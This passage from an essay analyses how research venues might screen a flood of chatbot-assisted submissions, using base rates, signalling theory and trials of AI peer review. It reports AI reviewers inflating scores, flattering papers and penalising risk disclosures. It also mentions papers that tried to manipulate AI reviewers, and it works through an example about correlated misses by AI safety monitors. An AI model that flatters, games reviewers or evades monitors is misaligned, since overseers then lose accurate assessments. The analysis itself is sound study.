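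Wrongly rejected work can also go unrecorded. Siler and colleagues could count a rejected paper as a success only if another journal later published it. The 189 they couldn't trace may have been worthless, or a few may have contained good ideas that their authors abandoned. Counting only the rejected papers that were later published therefore makes gatekeeping look less harmful than it is. This is the opposite bias to counting only famous outsiders, which exaggerates how successful outsiders are.

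LessWrong's public list of rejected posts would allow a similar study in alignment. Researchers could take every first post that the site rejected in one month of 2025 and, some years later, look for the same ideas in accepted work by the original author or anyone else. They would need specialists to judge whether the ideas were the same, since a vague framework can seem to have anticipated almost anything.

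## Comparing ways to screen submissions

Suppose a venue receives 1,000 submissions, of which 5 are good. The base rate, or the share of good work before screening, is 0.5%. A content screen, which judges the text, passes 80% of the good submissions and 5% of the bad ones. A credential screen, which judges the author's job and track record, passes 40% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. These figures are only illustrative, but we can use them to work out what happens when bad submissions increase tenfold.

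| Screen | Bad submissions received | Left to read | Good ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 995 | about 54 | 4 |
| Credential | 995 | about 12 | 2 |
| Content | 9,950 | about 500 | 4 |
| Credential | 9,950 | about 100 | 2 |

If a proper reading takes an hour, the content screen requires about 13 hours of reading per good paper before the increase and 125 hours after it. The screen's accuracy hasn't changed, but to bring the pile back to 54 it would have to pass only 0.5% of bad work. Overworked moderators will be tempted to use the credential screen because it takes a fifth of the reading, but it finds only half as many good papers and misses the three by outsiders.

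Real base rates can be much higher. ICLR, the machine-learning conference, reports that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. It rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by committee members. If it sent nearly all the other papers to review, about one in twelve accepted papers came from this group. Many of these authors are presumably students or researchers from other fields, so their acceptance rate is weak evidence about amateurs with grand frameworks, for whom nobody has measured the base rate.

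The odds also determine whether a paper is worth checking at all. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models a reader who can ignore a paper, check it or trust it unchecked. Let ρ be the chance that the paper is correct, V the value of using a correct result, D the damage from using a wrong one, and c the cost of checking. Checking pays only if

ρV ≥ c and (1 − ρ)D ≥ c.

With V = 1, D = 2 and c = 0.3, the reader checks papers whose chance of being correct is between 30% and 85%. If many more papers make attention scarcer and raise c to 0.6, the range narrows to 60–70%. Readers then ignore outsiders and stop checking established authors. In Kuhle's model, AI helps more outsiders get read only if it reduces the work of checking by a larger proportion than the work of writing.

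By the same rule, a paper with a 0.5% chance of being right is worth checking only if checking it takes less than 0.5% of the effort that a correct result would justify. Among papers that pass the content screen, the chance is about 7%, or 0.8% after the tenfold increase.

### Costly signals

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a feature that anyone could display can still separate good work from bad. Suppose being read is worth effort b to an author, and displaying the feature takes effort c₁ for an author with good work and c₂ for an author with bad work. If c₁ < b < c₂, only authors with good work will display the feature, so readers can rely on it as a costly signal.

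Fluent prose, equations and length used to be rough signs that a writer understood the subject, because they took longer to produce without that understanding. Ten clear pages with correct notation might have taken a week for someone who understood the subject and a year for someone who didn't. If both were willing to spend a month on being read, only the first would write the paper. With an LLM, both can produce it in an afternoon, so the paper no longer distinguishes them. A commenter on LessWrong called writing something yourself "a proof-of-work" that LLMs greatly weaken.

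The best evidence for this loss comes from job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where coders bid for short jobs. Before LLMs, an application that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. After LLMs spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without written signals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

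*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52% after a platform introduced an AI writing tool. Employers relied more on work histories, much as Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors to rely more on pedigree. These may be poor substitutes, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics, such as a worker's reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Scientific records are probably more informative, but editors can't use them to judge newcomers, who don't have any.

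Spence's theory also requires people to know how good their own work is. Allan Brooks believed in his discovery, so a fee or a long form would not have stopped him. To stop a sincere author with a wrong theory, a screen has to test the theory against the facts, for example by requiring a prediction that comes true.

### One author and nine methods

Ines, an invented author, is a hospital pharmacist who knows nobody in alignment. Two people check every prescription in her pharmacy, and she has noticed that they often miss the same mistakes. She expects the same when a developer uses two AI monitors to catch misbehaviour by a third system. If each monitor misses 20 of 100 planted faults and their errors are independent, there should be about 4 faults that both miss. Ines predicts at least 10, which would mean that a second monitor adds less protection than developers expect. In this example,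 she is right. English is her second language, and a chatbot drafted her paper.

The table compares nine ways of screening her paper. Most of the entries are judgments, because few venues have measured these effects.

| Method | Work for moderators | Cost to an honest newcomer | How people get round it | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching | Very little | High without contacts | Favours and unearned co-authorship | People who know no researchers |
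| Caps | Very little | Low with one paper | Spreading papers among submitters | Prolific authors, or newcomers if the cap targets them |
| AI-text detectors | Little, apart from appeals | Rewriting by hand | Paraphrasing | People who need help with English |
| Word limits | A few minutes per paper | Low | A chatbot writes the summary | Ideas that need a long argument |
| Predictions or bets | Settling the outcome | Waiting, and perhaps money | Reporting only the successes | Conceptual work and people with little money |
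| Code or machine-checked proofs | Little if software runs the check | Moderate, less with AI help | Easy tests or convenient assumptions | Conceptual work |
| Contests | High | Days of work, perhaps for nothing | Entering many variants | Ideas outside the set question |
| Mentoring | Very high | Weeks or months | Hard to fake for long | People without free time |
| AI review | Very little | Low | Writing to please the AI | Perhaps candid authors and unusual ideas |

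### Vouching, caps and detectors

Ines writes to six researchers and none of them replies. Vouching is a credible signal when a researcher risks some reputation on the paper, but how hard it is for an author to get depends on contacts as well as on the idea. Names also influence people who do read a paper. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which referees saw the same paper under different names. 23% recommended rejection when it listed only its Nobel laureate author, compared with 48% when it listed no names and 65% when it listed only the junior author.

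A cap on submissions doesn't directly affect Ines, who has one paper. For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 papers. Each author may also appear on only one paper that has no author eligible to review, and the conference will reject any excess at random. ICLR acknowledges that this gives qualified researchers a reason to offer "gift authorships" on work they didn't do.

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates by simulation that the rule for new authors would save about 4% of reviewing hours. Newcomers to the field made up about 29% of the simulated authors but led 76% of the blocked papers. The blocked papers were about as good as the ones the rule let in. The simulation probably understates the rule's benefit because it leaves out low-effort papers, which are among the rule's main targets. A much stricter cap of two papers per lead author saved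 24% of the hours but kept out about 6% of the best papers.

A detector would probably flag Ines's paper, and readers of a forum that automatically rejects flagged posts would never see her prediction. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of five detectors on 50,156 peer reviews, in which the detectors frequently labelled human-written reviews as AI-written when an LLM had only polished them. Even a low error rate would produce hundreds of false accusations at a large conference. ICLR therefore acted on suspected AI text in 2026 only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence of a violation. The Alignment Journal plans to treat a detector score as a reason for an editor to look more closely, not as grounds for rejection, so Ines's paper would be read under either policy.

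### Short claims, predictions and bets

A word limit saves the reader's time, but it is no longer much of a signal, because a chatbot can shorten anything. Ines can state her claim in 100 words. A limit would do more damage to an argument with ten connected steps, because a critic needs to see every step.

Arbuzov and colleagues describe two large trials of short submissions. In 2021 ASPLOS, a computer-systems conference, asked authors for a two-page abstract that answered six set questions, and sent about 55% of the papers on to full review. Its chairs warned that a flawed paper with a strong abstract could get through. In 2012 two divisions of the US National Science Foundation began asking for four-page preliminary proposals and turned down about three-quarters of them at that stage. Reviewers' workload fell by 26% in one division and 18% in the other. It also fell by 24% in comparison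 programmes that hadn't made the change, so the short proposals may have saved reviewers little work.

A stated prediction suits Ines well. If each monitor misses exactly 20 faults and their errors are independent, both will miss 10 or more of the same faults less than once in a thousand tests. A chatbot can't make a prediction come true, but it can produce many of them. Someone who makes 20 independent predictions, each with a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Moderators therefore need a public record that includes failed predictions.

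A bet costs authors money only if their prediction fails. With a $200 stake, the expected cost is $200 × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so it is $20 at p = 90% and $190 at p = 5%. But authors decide by their own estimate of p, which a flattering chatbot may have raised to nearly 100%. They would then submit their papers anyway and lose their money. A bet would also put off people with sound ideas who can't spare $200, and it can't be settled if the prediction is about machines that don't exist yet.

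### Code, proofs, contests and mentors

Ines's chatbot can write the code for her test, so the fact that it runs is weak evidence that the test works. A moderator learns much more by running the code on 100 faults that Ines has never seen, because she can't have tuned it to them. This takes time, and running a stranger's code safely takes some care. If the venue supplies the faults automatically, the check could take very little work per paper.

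A machine-checked proof is harder to fake, but it would settle only the easy part of her argument. Lean could verify that two independent monitors that each miss 20% of faults will both miss 4% of them on average. Her argument depends on whether real monitors make independent errors, and Lean can't check that.

Contests give outsiders a clear target and a promise that someone will read their work, but they take a lot of work to run, as ARC's 2022 contest did. Ines could enter only if someone ran a contest on AI monitors.

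A mentor could help Ines most, by improving the paper as well as judging it. For example, the mentor might point out that some faults may be harder to spot, so even monitors with very different training would miss the same ones. Ines could then compare monitors from different companies. But if 1,000 people apply for 20 places, a mentoring programme has to screen them first, and it faces the same base-rate problem as a forum. Ines also works full time, so a programme that required three months' leave would exclude her.

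### Trials of AI review

An AI reviewer can read every submission cheaply. At its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI gave no score or recommendation. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI reviews cost less than $1 each and took under a day in total.

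In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The AI reviews' largest advantage was in finding technical errors, but respondents also thought they contained more errors and overemphasized minor issues. In written comments, respondents most often complained that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Among reviewers and more senior committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI had missed points a person would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

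Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in copies of published papers. The system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. It found 76% of correctness errors but only 45% of errors about a paper's significance. They don't report how often the system objected to passages that were fine, which a base-rate calculation also requires, so we can't tell from these results how many good papers an AI screen would reject.

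AI reviewers had more power at Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three models scored 253 papers from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, and the organisers accepted 48. The average score was 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a paper with Gemini's average score would have reached the human experts if Gemini had been the only judge. Gemini's review called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its authors had reported only the favourable results.

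No human expert reviewed the 174 papers that the models rejected, so the trial can't show how many were good. It was more useful as a test of narrow checks. Software searched the web for every reference, and in more than half of the submissions it flagged at least one as possibly invented. Another check caught attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers in two papers.

AI can also help reviewers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports a trial in which an AI system privately sent reviewers suggestions about more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025. According to the Alignment Journal's summary, 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. Such suggestions should make reviews more useful to authors, but they don't reduce the number of papers people have to read.

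At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues tested whether the rules on reviewers' use of LLMs affect decisions. They randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a complete ban on LLMs or to a rule that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Acceptance rates were almost identical, at 27.0% and 26.5%. But in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of the others admitted a use that their rule prohibited. Because so many reviewers broke the rules, the trial compares the two policies but can't isolate the effect of LLMs, and venues can't count on human reviewers to be independent of AI.

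Shared errors are a problem for AI review in general. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* argues that two reviewers who see the same AI assessment may overlook the same faults, and that giving it to only one of them can work better. In Kuhle's model, an AI referee always accepts papers that agree with its own answer and accepts dissenting papers with probability r. If careful papers are right 80% of the time and r is below 25%, then on questions the AI gets wrong, most accepted papers will repeat its mistake, even if no author used AI. A forum that screened alignment theories this way could reject outsiders who had noticed something the AI got wrong.

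An AI reviewer would probably confirm Ines's arithmetic and might find earlier research on shared errors. However, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that AI reviewers give AI-written papers inflated scores, reward confident overclaiming and mark down statements that disclose risks. So if Ines writes that she tested only one pair of monitors, she may score lower than someone who claims to have solved monitoring.

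### A short claim, a check and then a reader

A venue can put the cheap methods first and save its readers for what is left. Take the 9,955 submissions from the larger flood, again with illustrative rates:

1. Software checks that the references exist, that the author has defined the main terms and that the paper makes a definite claim. It passes 90% of good papers and 20% of bad ones, which leaves about 1,995.
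2. A moderator spends two minutes on a short statement of each claim and passes 80% of the good papers and 5% of the bad ones. This takes about 66 hours and leaves 103 papers.
3. A specialist reads each of the 103 for an hour.

People spend about 170 hours in total and find 3.6 of the 5 good papers on average, compared with about 500 hours of reading to find 4 when the content screen is used alone. Ines would do well here because she has real references, a definite claim and a prediction that a moderator can understand in two minutes.

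Most of the saving depends on the software check, which authors can learn to pass. If chatbots polish papers until they meet its requirements, and it passes 80% of bad papers instead of 20%, the human work rises to about 670 hours. The calculation also treats the two stages as independent, but a bad paper that passes the software check may also have an impressive summary, and a good paper with unfamiliar vocabulary may fail both stages.

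The Alignment Journal's plan would reduce the harm from false alarms. At first, its AI would only alert the editor to serious problems that the editor can easily verify. If it proves accurate, the journal may automatically return flagged papers with an explanation. Authors could resubmit once they affirm that they have considered the criticism and fixed any real problems. A false alarm would then take up an afternoon of Ines's time. But an author whose chatbot can answer every criticism could affirm the same thing and resubmit the same day.

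Arbuzov and colleagues propose a more elaborate version for conferences. An AI first returns the weakest fifth of papers to their authors. Other authors then rank short summaries of the rest, with twenty people seeing each summary, and only the top 30% of all submissions get full reviews. In their simulation, this takes 3.4 expert hours per paper instead of 6 and accepts 95.5% of the papers that rank between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% under the present system. However, one author of each submission has to serve as a reader. At a machine-learning conference, most of these readers would be researchers, but on a forum full of chatbot-assisted theories, many would have submitted such theories themselves.

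Early rejection has worked reasonably well among professionals. In 2021 AAAI rejected 37% of its papers after two reviews, and a natural experiment suggested that only 2.9% of those would otherwise have been accepted. But the final human reading is unreliable. In two experiments, NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees, and the second rejected about half of what the first accepted. Even if Ines's submission reaches a specialist, the decision may depend on which specialist reads it.

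The combination is least helpful to a sound idea that contains nothing to check. The early argument about superintelligent machines included no data, code or near-term prediction, so a moderator would have judged it on a two-minute impression.

A venue would also struggle to find out how many good papers it was rejecting. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest sending a random 5% of the papers the AI rejects on to the next stage. If the venue fully read 5% of everything it rejected in the illustration, each audit would take about 490 hours, and roughly one audit in 14 would find a good paper. Ines's method would take much less work. The venue could take 50 sound but little-known papers, have them rewritten in the style of newcomers' submissions and plant them in the queue with the moderators' general consent. The share rejected would estimate the false-rejection rate to within about 13 percentage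 points.
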